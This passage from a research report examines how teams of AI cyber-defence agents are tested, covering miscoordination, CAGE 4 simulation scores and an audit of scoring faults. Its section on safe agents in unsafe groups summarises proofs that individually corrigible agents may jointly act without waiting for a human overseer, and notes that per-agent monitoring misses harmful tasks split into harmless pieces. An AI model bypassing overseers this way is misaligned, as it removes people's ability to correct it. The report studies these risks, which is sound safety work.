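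(9/13)² + (4/13)² = 97/169 ≈ 57%.

Each loses about 3.1 points on average, compared with an average of 0.5 when exactly one isolates.

Game theory identifies these three equilibria but does not predict which one separately built agents will reach, or whether they will reach any. A supplier that tests its agent alone finds that the agent loses 1 by isolating and 10 by observing, so it ships an agent that always isolates. If both suppliers do this, each agent loses 4 every time, and their combined behaviour is not an equilibrium. Training with a partner that still acts at random also produces an agent that always isolates, because the agent then loses an average of 2.5 by isolating and 5 by observing.

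Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* that teams of defence agents trained with simple methods often settle on joint policies that are worse than the best available, partly because the agents explore at random. They also give an example of miscoordination, in which several agents that update a firewall's list of permitted traffic at the same moment could leave it contradictory or open to attack. The guidelines offer advice from cyber defence specialists, several of them at defence firms or the UK's defence laboratory, but do not measure how often such problems occur.

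A convention often solves the problem. If each agent has a number and the lower-numbered agent always isolates the laptop, the pair loses 1 point in total instead of 6.2. Numbers also help when both agents are copies of one product, which would otherwise respond to the same alert in the same way and miscoordinate every time. Mavroudis and colleagues similarly recommend including each agent's identity in its observations when agents share a policy. However, all the suppliers must support the convention, and each agent must know whether the other is working. If the lower-numbered agent has crashed and the other doesn't know, neither agent isolates the laptop.

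A designer can also train all the agents as if they were a single agent that chooses every action, which removes miscoordination during training. But the number of combined actions grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has ten possible actions, two agents have 100 combinations and the wholesaler's five have 100,000. Mavroudis and colleagues therefore consider this method practical only for small groups. It would also require the suppliers to open their products to one another.

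### Partners that keep changing

Most tests rely on the system behaving in use as it did in the test. An environment is stationary if the same action in the same situation always has the same chance of producing each result. When several agents learn at once, each makes the environment non-stationary for the others, a difficulty that Mavroudis and colleagues list as the "moving target problem".

The earlier reward deducts one point for each lost hour of staff time and fifty for each captured server. Suppose an intruder left alone on a laptop will eventually capture one server, and the restoring agent takes four hours to rebuild an isolated laptop. The isolating agent then does best to isolate any laptop whose chance of holding an intruder exceeds 4/50, or 8%. If an update cuts the rebuilding time to half an hour, the best threshold falls to 1%. If the isolating agent keeps learning, it will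 begin to isolate many machines that it used to leave alone. The restoring agent may then face a queue, which slows rebuilding and changes the best threshold again. Even if both agents passed their tests before the update, those results reveal little about how the pair will behave after it.

Learning can also prevent agents from settling at all. Suppose each agent in the two-defender game chooses whatever would have been best against the other's previous action. If both isolate, each finds that it should have observed, so next time both observe. Each then finds that it should have isolated, so both switch back. Their loss alternates between 4 and 10 forever, averaging 7, which is worse than if they chose at random. If only one agent may change at a time, they reach a good equilibrium after one change.

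A contest between attackers and defenders can cycle for a different reason. In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one other and loses to the third, so no move is best and a player who keeps switching to beat the last move makes no lasting progress. The wholesaler could face a similar cycle. Its deception agent plants simple decoys, which catch an attacking agent that tries every server it finds. The attacker switches to an agent that inspects each server and skips any that looks fake. The deception agent then removes the decoys and makes the real servers look like honeypots, so the new attacking agent skips them. The attacker returns to the first agent, which gets in, and the deception agent returns to simple decoys. Each change defeats the latest opponent, but after four changes both sides are back where they began. A supplier that tests a new version only against the newest attackers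 would miss the cycle.

One answer is for the deception agent to choose its defence at random instead of trying to predict the attacker. Suppose there are two kinds of attacker, and each of the two defences stops all attacks of a different kind and none of the other. If the agent picks each defence with equal probability, it stops half of all attacks on average, whichever kind the attacker sends. The guarantee fails if the attacker can see which defence is in place or invents a third kind of attack. Mavroudis and colleagues suggest rotating policies or adding randomness because attackers can learn a predictable policy by probing it. They also note that randomness makes it harder for agents to learn good joint policies, so it may confuse teammates as well as attackers.

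The company can also fix its agents' policies and test them together again whenever one changes. If each of its five agents receives a monthly update on its own schedule, the combination changes 60 times a year. If the company installs all the updates on one day each month, it changes 12 times. Between updates, only the outside attacking agent can then change. However, an agent with a fixed policy cannot learn between updates, so it may respond badly to a new attack.

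### Attackers who choose the conditions

Engineers often estimate the risk of a failure from how often it has happened. This works when the conditions that cause the failure arise by chance. Suppose a pause in traffic followed by a burst makes the isolating agent cut off the order database nine times out of ten. If that pattern occurs by accident on one day in 1,000, the daily risk is 0.09%. An intruder who discovers the pattern can produce it every day, which raises the daily risk to 90% even though none of the wholesaler's agents has changed.

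The records also depend on how attackers responded to the defence. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) studies patient attackers who know a lot about their target, sometimes including its defences. Such an attacker may stay hidden from a capable defender and act more boldly against a weak one. A month with no recorded intrusions could therefore mean that there were no intruders or that the intruders avoided detection.

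Past frequencies are still a fair guide to accidents such as disk failures, because nobody chooses when they happen. For attacks, game theory can base an estimate on what an attacker would gain instead of on counts of past attacks. In Huang and Zhu's model, the defender does not know whether a user is legitimate, and the attacker does not know whether the defender is sophisticated. Both update their beliefs as they watch each other over several stages. Huang and Zhu compute an equilibrium, in which each side's plan is the best one given its beliefs and the other side's plan, and offer it as a prediction of what both will do. They apply the method to a standard model of a chemical plant and conclude that defence at the final stage usually comes too late against a well-prepared attacker.

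The prediction covers only two players and the actions and losses that the researchers wrote into the model. It also assumes that both sides understand the basic game, even if each is unsure about the other. Deception is meant to break that assumption. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes hypergames, in which the attacker and the defender each have their own version of the game and may be wrong about the available moves or what the other side wants. For example, an attacker who mistakes a decoy for a payroll server is playing a different game from the defender. Hypergames can represent this, but someone has to specify each player's mistaken version. On the wholesaler's network, where decoys can mislead friendly agents too, there might be six versions to specify.

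### Safe agents in unsafe groups

A corrigible agent lets people oversee it and shut it down. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of agents may not be corrigible even if every agent in it is. The wholesaler therefore can't establish that its group is corrigible just by checking each agent.

They start from an existing model with one agent, which can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The action is worth some amount u to both the agent and the person, and switching off is worth 0. The agent is unsure of u. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives, since good actions go ahead and harmful ones don't. Agrawal and colleagues use a version in which the person makes mistakes and approves with probability

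e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means a more erratic person. If the agent's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is willing to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An agent is thus less willing to wait when it is surer of its own judgement or has less faith in the person's.

In the two-agent example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. With σ and β both set to 1, an agent on its own will wait if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, so each would wait if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's.

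Suppose both agents plan to wait. The first expects 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from acting, so it acts. The second now expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too. Neither then gains by going back to waiting. An agent acts to stop the manager from choosing to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to do harm. The only equilibrium without random choices is for both agents to ignore the manager.

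The margins are small, and 0.48 is suspiciously close to the limit of 0.5, but the effect doesn't depend on being so close. The researchers' formulas show that both agents acting is an equilibrium in this example whenever each values its own campaign at more than 0.3 and the other's at the negative of that value, though there may be other equilibria.

The proof assumes two agents and one overseer, who all receive the same payoff. It also assumes that the agents act at the same time, cannot communicate, and know each other's beliefs, which are fixed. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that a group of any number of corrigible agents is corrigible if the value of their actions together is the sum of the actions' separate values. This condition may nearly hold when agents isolate two unrelated laptops, but not when one agent isolates the login server while another needs it to repair a machine.

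The researchers call the positive result "knife-edge" because a small departure from simple addition can break it. In their example, an agent with a mean of 0.4 stops waiting if running both actions adds 0.15, because the total of 0.55 is above the limit. An agent with a mean of 0.2 would still wait when the other acted, so agents well inside the limit can tolerate some interaction. They also say failure is the norm across many ways of combining values, but leave the supporting plots to a longer version of the paper.

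An earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates the problem with an example closer to cyber defence, though outside their formal framework. Two countries' agents detect a threat to undersea cables. If both agents wait for approval, each country gains 6, and if both act, each gains 3. If only one acts, its country gains 4 and the other gains 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so the group fails the researchers' test of corrigibility. But an agent expects to do better by acting than by waiting only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act, so trust between the countries could keep both agents waiting.

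The simplest reply is to remove the option of acting without approval. If the wholesaler's permission system blocks an isolation until a person approves it, the agent's incentives no longer matter. A playbook that always requests approval would have the same effect. But both make the defence as slow as the person, and companies adopt defence agents largely to avoid that delay. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, instead work out what a defending agent must believe about the game and about human rationality to remain willing to ask for supervision while facing an adversary. They show that an agent can remain corrigible in some conflicts. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the result covers a special case in which the attacker doesn't know about the human overseer but the overseer knows the attacker's actions.

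Safety properties other than corrigibility may behave differently in groups. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that many fail to carry over from single agents to groups, including the ability to monitor agents. He cites Makins and colleagues, who found that checking each agent's actions separately fails when an attacker splits a harmful task into pieces that look harmless. The wholesaler could have this problem if an intruder controlled both a friendly red agent that maps the network and a restoring agent that copies files.

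### What formal methods can guarantee

For a small enough system, a computer can check every possible state, a method called model checking. Suppose the order database server is either updated or outdated, isolated or connected, and quiet or busy, which makes eight states. A program could apply the agents' rules to all eight and would either find the database cycle or prove that the model has none. Each added machine multiplies the number of states, so engineers soon have to simplify the model, and a proof about a simplified model may not hold for the real network. If the engineer forgot to include the burst of reconnections after a restart, the program would miss the cycle.

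Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no procedure, however long it runs, can decide for every agent that an attacker might have modified whether it will ever stop being corrigible. The proof uses the same fact about computer programs that rules out a general shortcut in Life. But he also shows that a procedure can certify safety over a limited number of steps in a manageable amount of computing time. For an agent built to his design, he proves an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation, even if the agent has learned its goals slightly wrongly and creates further agents. A company that buys agents from several suppliers would not get this guarantee, because it depends on how each agent is built.

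Other guarantees don't require inspecting the agents' internals. Mavroudis and colleagues recommend "authorised bounds", a clear policy on which actions an agent may take. For example, if a gateway never allows the login server and its backup to be isolated at the same time, and no agent can bypass the gateway, then that failure can't happen under any joint policy. But the company has to know which combinations of actions are dangerous before it can forbid them.

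Probability theory can also put an upper limit on how often correlated failures happen. If each of five agents fails on at most 1% of days, there will be a failure on at most 5% of days, however strongly the agents' failures are connected. The guarantee is much weaker for backups. If the restoring agent checks the isolating agent's work and each is wrong 1% of the time, both could be wrong together as much as 1% of the time, unless the company knows that their errors are independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) aims to certify the reliability of groups of agents without assuming independence. It cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues of a triage system with three agents, in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as independence would imply. The multiple could be quite different for agents that isolate machines.

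Both limits hold only if the 1% is each agent's failure rate while the others are running. A supplier that tested its agent alone has not measured that rate.

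## Simulation studies of teams of defence agents

A supplier can measure how an agent behaves alongside others by running them together many times in a simulator. The most widely used simulator for learned cyber defence is CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym).

The UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have used CybORG for a series of public competitions, the CAGE challenges. In the first two, entrants built a single agent to defend a small company network, and in the third they built several agents to protect a network of drones (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023, *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*). CAGE Challenge 4, which closed in May 2024, put a team of agents on a company network. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) presents the team as a way to avoid the difficulty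 of covering a large company with one agent.

### The simulated network

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a layout of seven zones shared by five defence agents. A headquarters has public, administrative and office zones, and two deployed networks each have a restricted zone and an operational zone. The attacker starts in a contractor's network that nobody defends, so the team can never remove it completely. Each zone has 4 to 16 machines, and the number varies from run to run (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024, *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*).

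A run lasts 500 steps. A defence agent can analyse a machine for malware, remove malicious programs, restore the machine to an earlier clean state, set up a decoy service, or block and reopen traffic to a zone. Removing programs takes three steps and restoring a machine takes five. Simulated employees use the network and sometimes fall for phishing emails, which gives the attacker another way in.

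The attacker follows a script with fixed probabilities. For example, when it scans a machine for services to attack, it is equally likely to use a fast scan, which raises an alert 75% of the time, or a slow scan, which does so 25% of the time.

The team starts at zero and only loses points, so a score closer to zero is better. It loses 1 to 3 points when an employee cannot use a service that the attacker has degraded, and up to 10 when the attacker disrupts the most critical service. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593. All five agents receive the same total, but each sees only its own zones, so an agent can lose points for an intrusion it could not see or stop. This makes it harder for the agent to learn which of its actions helped.

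Each agent has its own zones, which rules out many of the clashes that could happen at the wholesaler. Two agents never restore the same server, and no agent can undo another's repairs. Blocking traffic is the main action that affects another agent's zone. A good CAGE score is therefore evidence that agents can share work that has already been divided between them.

### Hand-written rules and learned policies

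The winning entry in CAGE 4 scored −113.81 and the runner-up −118.46. KEEP, the best-known learned defender, came fifth of 14 with −193.68. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes KEEP as the best CAGE 4 policy that does not use hand-written rules. If this is right, all four entries above it relied on such rules to some extent, but nobody can check how much because none of those teams released its code.

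Memory seems to explain part of the difference. The simulator reports each alert only once, but the winning team kept a flag on every suspicious machine until an agent had cleaned it. Singh and colleagues tested similar additions to a learned defender. Its score improved by 12% when it kept a record of past alerts, by a further 42% when it also received evidence of malicious files, and by another 11% when it received a record of contacts with decoys.

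KEEP's designers wanted a defender that could handle changes to the network. Earlier learned defenders treated a network as a fixed list of machines, and King and colleagues note that reordering the list could make some of them no better than random. KEEP represents the network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines between them. It applies the same learned calculation to every machine, so it can defend an additional laptop without retraining. A company like the wholesaler would need that, since its network changes every month.

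Singh and colleagues combined rules with learning in a defender called H-MARL. Each agent has one learned policy for investigating machines and another for cleaning them, and a higher-level policy chooses between the two. In H-MARL Expert, the higher-level policy is a hand-written rule to clean up if there are signs of compromise and otherwise investigate. This version scored −129.53, which would have placed third in the competition. The score fell to −181.62 when the higher-level policy was learned too, and to −237.61 when all the levels learned at the same time.

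In the same experiments, Singh and colleagues compared two teams that differed in their critic, the part of the program that estimates how well things are going during reinforcement learning. In one team, each agent had a separate critic that received information only about that agent's zones. The other team had a critic that received information about the whole network. The second team did better in training but worse in the final test, scoring −245.66 against −179.80. The researchers' explanation is that the agents could not use the critic's information once they had to act on their own limited views. A supplier that judged the teams by their training results would have chosen the one that did worse in the final test.

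Teams can also behave in ways their scores don't show. The table gives the average number of recoveries, which are actions that remove malicious programs or restore a machine.

| Defender | Score | Recoveries of infected machines | Recoveries of clean machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critics, no higher level | −180 | 10.45 | 27.99 |
| H-MARL, learned higher level | −181.62 | 5.79 | 3.74 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | 6.07 | 2.20 |

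The top two defenders score almost the same, but one interrupts clean machines more than seven times as often, a difference the wholesaler's staff would notice immediately.

H-MARL Expert achieved its result without blocking traffic, the action most likely to interfere with other zones. When Singh and colleagues added a learned policy for blocking and a rule that used it a quarter of the time when nothing looked wrong, the Expert version became unstable in training, while the version with a learned higher level handled the change. The penalty for cutting off employees may be enough to explain the instability, so it is not clear evidence that the agents interfered with each other.

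### Decoys in the second challenge

*Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines what each action by two trained defenders achieved, rather than how the defenders scored. Both came from CAGE Challenge 2, in which one agent protects the network. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the attacks that would otherwise have given the intruder privileged access to a machine, but removing malicious programs often achieved nothing. The two defenders followed different strategies, although they had trained for the same task.

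The 94% figure is the best case, from contests against scripted attackers. It shows that a learned defender can come to depend heavily on decoys, which is a weakness if the next attacker knows how to avoid them.

### Orders that disappear

Most comparisons between CAGE 4 defenders use a single average score for each. Rice and colleagues audited what this score measures in KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which they chose because both have public code and trained policies. They first reproduced the published results, with scores of −191.34 for KEEP and −131.34 for H-MARL Expert. They then recorded what happened at every step of each run and compared it with what the agents had been told to do.

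They found that the simulator discards orders to busy agents without reporting an error. Suppose an agent starts a five-step restore of one server at step 100 and receives an order to restore another at step 102. The simulator ignores the second order and records the agent as asleep for that step. It also deducts one point from the team, because every order to restore a machine carries a one-point penalty, even if the order has no effect. The challenge's reward tables do not list this penalty, and its documentation does not include whether an agent is busy in the information that agents are supposed to receive.

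KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their designers added a check that stops them from giving orders while busy. When Rice and colleagues switched the check off, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −286.90 and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −282.41. In all 100 of H-MARL Expert's runs, its agents carried out the same action at every step as before, so its lower score did not reflect any change on the simulated network.

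The penalty for restoring machines also distorts the comparison between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. It accounts for 41.4% of the points KEEP loses, and for 40.3 of the 50.89 points by which KEEP trails H-MARL Expert. H-MARL Expert scores better mostly because it restores about half as many machines. How much that should count depends on what an hour of downtime costs a real company.

The discarded orders matter most when one program gives orders to another. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple supervisor, a rule that can see which machines the attacker really controls and orders the responsible agent to restore them. It was designed separately from both defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Against a damaging attacker that the researchers also wrote, only 60.5% of the supervisor's orders to KEEP's agents took effect, and 35.8% of its orders to H-MARL Expert's. When the supervisor waited until an agent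 was free, about 99% took effect, and the average score improved by a further 172.7 points for KEEP and 316.3 for H-MARL Expert.

These lost orders fit the definition of emergent behaviour. The supervisor chose the right machines and the defenders worked as intended, but together they dropped up to two-thirds of the orders. A similar fault could occur at the wholesaler if the restoring agent ignored requests while reinstalling a server and the isolating agent assumed the requests had been received.

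For a month, the fault misled the researchers into thinking that decoys were harmful. They had compared two rule-based defenders under the supervisor, and the one that also placed decoys did 243.6 points worse. Much of this gap arose because placing decoys kept its agents busy, so the simulator discarded many of the supervisor's orders and many of the defender's own. When orders were held until agents were free, the gap shrank to 40.7 points.

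At least one published defender has probably lost orders in the same way. Castro and colleagues tested a defender that uses a language model and grouped 499 of its decisions from one run by the reasons it gave. In one group of 101 decisions, the typical reason was that the agent would analyse a machine while a decoy was still being set up, but the simulator discards any order to do so during the setup.

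### How much of a score is luck

KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, giving a higher probability to those it rates more highly. The challenge's testing program fixes the random numbers that create each network, so that every entrant faces the same 100 situations, but it does not fix those that KEEP uses to choose. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP through the same 100 situations four times with different random choices. Within a single situation, its score varied with a standard deviation of 59.39 points. Between situations, the standard deviation was only 21.03. The share of the variance that comes from KEEP's own choices, and from everything that follows from them, is therefore

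59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) ≈ 88.9%.

The same numbers give the uncertainty of a published average. Over 100 runs, the standard error is

√(59.39² + 21.03²) / √100 ≈ 6.3 points.

The top two entries in the competition were 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, the competition did not establish which entry was better, and it would take about 1,500 runs of each for a gap of that size to equal two standard errors. Nobody can check that assumption without the entries' code.

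The averages also hide rare, heavy losses. In the median situation, KEEP's four scores had a standard deviation of 36.5 points, but in the most variable one it was 335.4. Depending on a few early choices, the same policy on the same network could finish the day with little harm or lose hundreds of points. Without the five most variable situations, the share of the variance due to KEEP's choices falls to 72%. A company worried about runaway chains of isolation would want to see the results for those five situations more than it would want the average.

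If KEEP always takes the action it rates highest, with no randomness, its score drops to −552.22, almost three times the usual loss. The policy evidently works only as a mixture of actions, so a supplier that made its agent predictable to simplify testing could end up selling a much worse agent.

### Attackers who leave the script

*SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of reinforcement learning in security, identifies testing against a fixed attacker as one of the field's most common mistakes, and CAGE 4 shows that such testing can miss a great deal.

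Singh and colleagues tested H-MARL Expert against three versions of the attacker. One always scanned quietly, one always scanned fast, and one attacked only the most critical service. H-MARL Expert scored between −99.54 and −173.17. The quiet attacker did the least damage because its slow scans left it less time to attack. Rice and colleagues tested KEEP against eight more scripted attackers, and it scored between −98.52 and −205.66. Seven of the eight did less harm than the standard attacker, so a tester who ran only these tests could reasonably have concluded that KEEP was robust.

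The defenders were also tested against a new attacker called Wrecker, which has the same actions as the standard attacker but gains full control of machines faster and spends more time disrupting services on machines it already controls. Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136.43 to −842.76. Wrecker does not learn or respond to the defence, and its settings were not optimised.

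In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) searched for effective attacks by training a language model to devise strategies in the simulator, rewarding it for the damage each strategy did to a working defender. Losses for four leading CAGE 4 defenders rose by 628% on average. In CyberWheel, another simulator with a single defender, the attacks cut the defender's reward by more than 99%. After training, the seven-billion-parameter model did more damage than much larger models.

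Wrecker increased losses about sixfold without search, so these weaknesses may not be hard to find. The comparison is rough because it covers two defenders instead of four, and because Rice and colleagues built Wrecker from a template designed by Masukawa and colleagues.

The trained attacker in *Trident* also had an advantage that real intruders often lack, because it practised repeatedly against the defender it was going to face, and that defender never changed. An intruder who tried this on the wholesaler's network would probably be noticed. But defence agents are commercial products, so a well-funded attacker could buy the same one and practise on a private copy. The more customers a supplier has, the more familiar attackers are likely to be with its agents.

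Training against the harder attacker helped only a little. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker in three separate attempts, with average gains of 25.5, 72.4 and 109.3 points, compared with the more than 900 points KEEP had lost against Wrecker. When they repeated the exercise with a milder version of Wrecker, the extra training made KEEP worse against that version in two of three attempts.

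### Training the same defender again

A published policy comes from one training attempt, and another attempt with the same program could turn out differently. Rice and colleagues tested this by training KEEP from scratch. The released training program used only one network layout for practice and discarded 20 of every 25 practice runs. They first repaired the layout fault, and they generated only the five runs that the program would have used.

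Each training update adjusts the policy after a batch of practice runs. After 2,000 updates, three attempts that differed only in their random numbers scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. The released policy averages −191.34, so one attempt matched it and two fell short. The scores spanned 126.7 points, more than twice the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The best and worst attempts were both still improving at the end, so longer training might have narrowed the range.

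The researchers also trained KEEP with and without its check for busy agents, in four pairs of runs. After 100 updates, the version trained without the check scored 454 to 1,654 points higher in every pair. From 200 updates onwards, it scored 63 to 460 points lower in every pair, even when the researchers added the check for testing. They do not know which of several differences in the training caused the reversal. All four pairs agree, but four are too few for the result to be statistically conclusive.

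A monthly update could therefore change how one of the wholesaler's agents behaves alongside the others, even if the supplier retrained it with the same program and data.

### What a published score should disclose

Rice and colleagues examined five published comparisons of CAGE 4 defenders or attackers, including the competition's own leaderboard. None gave enough information to tell whether its scores were comparable. One compared the score of a seven-agent team with those of five-agent teams. Another reported that 61% of KEEP's recoveries were correct, without defining "correct". Rice and colleagues got 45.6% when they counted a recovery as correct if the attacker had really been on the restored machine, and 71.6% when they required only that KEEP had received an alert about it.

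They propose that anyone who publishes a score should disclose five things:

- which trained policy and which version of the code produced it, and whether the policy is the released one or a retrained copy
- how the policy chooses its actions, which random numbers and how many runs the test used, and what any stated margin of error covers
- what the test scored, by what rule and on which version of the network
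- which attacker the defender faced
- whether counts of actions are orders given or actions carried out, and how many machines the defender restored

The CAGE 2 leaderboard met more of this standard than its successor. It gave a confidence interval for each entry, based on 1,000 runs under each set of conditions.

The audit covers one simulator and two defenders, and its supervisor is a scripted rule, so its figures may not apply elsewhere. The checklist would be useful for any simulated defender, but a mixed group of agents needs at least one more item, a list of the other agents running and their versions.

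### Strangers on the same network

The same designers built all five agents in a CAGE 4 team and trained them for a common reward, whereas the wholesaler's agents come from different suppliers. A national scheme would add agents that work for other companies and have no reason to minimise the wholesaler's losses. The only part of CAGE 4 that corresponds to a second organisation is the contractor's network, which has no defenders.

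Researchers could run a first cross-play test with existing defenders. Filling each of the five positions with an agent from either KEEP or H-MARL Expert would give 32 possible teams, 30 of them mixed. If a mixed team scored much worse than both original teams, that would suggest that each original team relies on habits the other does not share. The main obstacle is that KEEP and H-MARL Expert need incompatible versions of the same supporting software, so Rice and colleagues had to run them in separate environments.

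It would also be hard to find out why a mixed team failed. The standard testing program does not record how many points were lost at each step or which machines the attacker controlled. CybORG has a function that should break down the team's losses by machine, but it stops with an error. To separate emergent behaviour from one agent's mistakes, a tester needs those records and runs in which each agent works alone.

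### Training attackers and defenders together

In the CAGE 4 experiments, the attacker follows a fixed script regardless of what the defenders learn. In *Trident*, the attacker learns while the defenders stay fixed. Singh and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for future work. Masukawa and colleagues present their platform as a way to develop both sides together, but report results only from training the attacker. None of these experiments could therefore reveal cycling between attackers and defenders, or any tactic that arises because both sides keep learning.

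The attacker in *Trident* came closest to developing an unplanned strategy. It began to avoid decoys and to change which machines it attacked first as conditions changed. Masukawa and colleagues say that scripted attackers did not show either behaviour. The standard CAGE 4 attacker already has an action for detecting decoys, which makes the avoidance less surprising. Still, the avoidance suggests that the protection decoys gave in the second challenge might not last against an attacker that learns.

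Training both sides together in CAGE 4 would still miss an important tactic, planting false evidence to make defenders overreact. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad's *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* is motivated by attackers who tamper with monitoring data for this purpose, much as an intruder might trick the wholesaler's isolating agent into cutting off the login server. None of the CAGE 4 attacker's nine actions plants false evidence, so it can provoke a defender only by making a real attack noisy. The defenders would therefore get no practice at doubting forged alarms, however long the two sides trained.

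## Experiments with live agents on emulated networks

The attackers in CAGE 4 cannot plant false evidence because nobody programmed that action. An emulated network runs real operating systems and services, so an agent with a command line can do anything the software allows. Logins also take time, commands fail halfway, and logs are incomplete, as on a working network. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) describes an attack in which the intruder rewrites a script that a server runs on a schedule, and no alert appears until the server next runs it.

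This realism takes a lot of time and work. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) estimates that building an experimental environment from scratch may take a year or more. Emulation is harder than simulation because every action has to work on the network, whereas a simulator only needs code to represent it. Runs are also slow. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) cites an attacking agent whose practice runs took 20 to 30 minutes each on a small emulated network. At that speed, a million consecutive runs would take 38 to 57 years.

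Researchers therefore usually train agents in a simulator. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), which moved its defender to real software, notes that most comparable work also tests agents only in the simulator. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) models an existing emulated network but leaves out tests on that network, saying they would be "a major work in itself, without much precedent".

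### What changes outside the simulator

Some agents cope well with the move from a simulator to an emulated network. *NASimEmu* (2023) describes an attacking agent that trained in a simulator and then ran on an emulated network of ten virtual machines, where it broke into machines and used them to reach areas behind a firewall. Real connections sometimes failed, but the agent recovered by trying again, because a failed action left its observations unchanged and the same observations usually led it to the same action. Repeating actions in this way could do harm in a defence agent. If the wholesaler's restoring agent got no confirmation that a reinstallation had begun, it might start another one on top of the first.

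The original CybORG report found worse results, with policies trained in simulation succeeding only 66% of the time on a matching emulated network, according to Du and Kiekintveld. They generally blame gaps between simulation and emulation on slow logins, commands that partly fail, services that depend on one another and ordinary user traffic, but do not say which of these caused CybORG's failures.

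*ARENA* (2026) offers a way to find out why an agent, such as the wholesaler's isolating agent, might work in one test network and fail in another. It sorts the causes into four kinds. The new network's logs may arrange their information differently. The agent may be unable to tell which machine a suspicious address belongs to. It may use up its permitted searches before it finds the intruder, or it may misread the policy it is supposed to follow. These failures can look identical from outside, so the design lets a tester vary the attacker, the network, the agent and the policy checks separately.

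A better simulator can remove some of the causes. *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) describes a system that automatically generates a simulator from an emulated network, so an agent has the same observations and actions in both. Training in the simulator takes a fraction of the time it takes in the emulator. The researchers built the system for agents that attack networks and still call it experimental.

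Any test environment needs simulated staff. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that without them, a defence agent may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic.

### Three tests on real software

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, set language-model defenders against a live language-model attacker. Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026), in *COHORT*, had language-model agents change a network's settings, then replayed an attack to see whether the changes helped. Du and Kiekintveld trained a defender by reinforcement learning directly on an emulated network with simulated staff and scripted attackers, although they call it an "operational network".

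| Study | Number of runs | Independent defence agents | Did the attacker adapt? | Side effects on services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Four defended sessions on two commercial ranges; number not stated for two simpler networks | Up to 30, one per machine | Yes, within a session | Not measured |
| Frydman and colleagues | 179 runs, with 1,782 attempted changes | None; one team with divided roles | No | Two connection tests |
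| Du and Kiekintveld | Five training attempts per method | One agent | No | Part of the score, not reported separately |

### Firewall rules that work only on paper

Frydman and colleagues built office networks of three sizes, using the real software of commercial firewalls and routers. One agent proposed a change, a second wrote the commands, and a third criticised them and could ask for revisions. A program then repeated exactly the same attack. The change counted as a success if fewer of the attack's steps worked and the compromised machine could still reach both another machine on the network and a page on the internet.

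The full team succeeded in 46.7% of attempts, compared with 10.7% for a single agent that did all three jobs. Success varied widely with the type of change. Hardening individual machines, for instance by removing permission to run a tool the attacker used, succeeded in 63.3% of 341 attempts, while filtering traffic at firewalls and other network devices succeeded in 5.8% of 139. The agents wrote many of the failed filtering rules correctly but put them on a device that the attack did not pass through, or below another rule that had already let the traffic in.

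This fault could not have appeared in CybORG, where an agent blocks traffic to a zone with a single action and does not choose a device or the order of rules. A defender that relied on blocking could therefore do well in the simulator and poorly on real equipment.

The critic also had a side effect. When the team revised its work in response to the critic's advice instead of ignoring it, the share of changes that succeeded rose from 38.6% to 46.7%, but the share that broke one of the two connections rose from 5.7% to 12%. Frydman and colleagues attribute the additional broken connections to more aggressive controls. Nobody designed the critic to break more connections, so this is a modest case of emergent behaviour, although it occurred in a team that configures defences rather than among independent defence agents.

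The two connection tests would miss much other damage. Some of the successful changes stopped users from running a common encryption program. If the wholesaler's nightly backup used that program, the backup would fail, but both tests would still pass.

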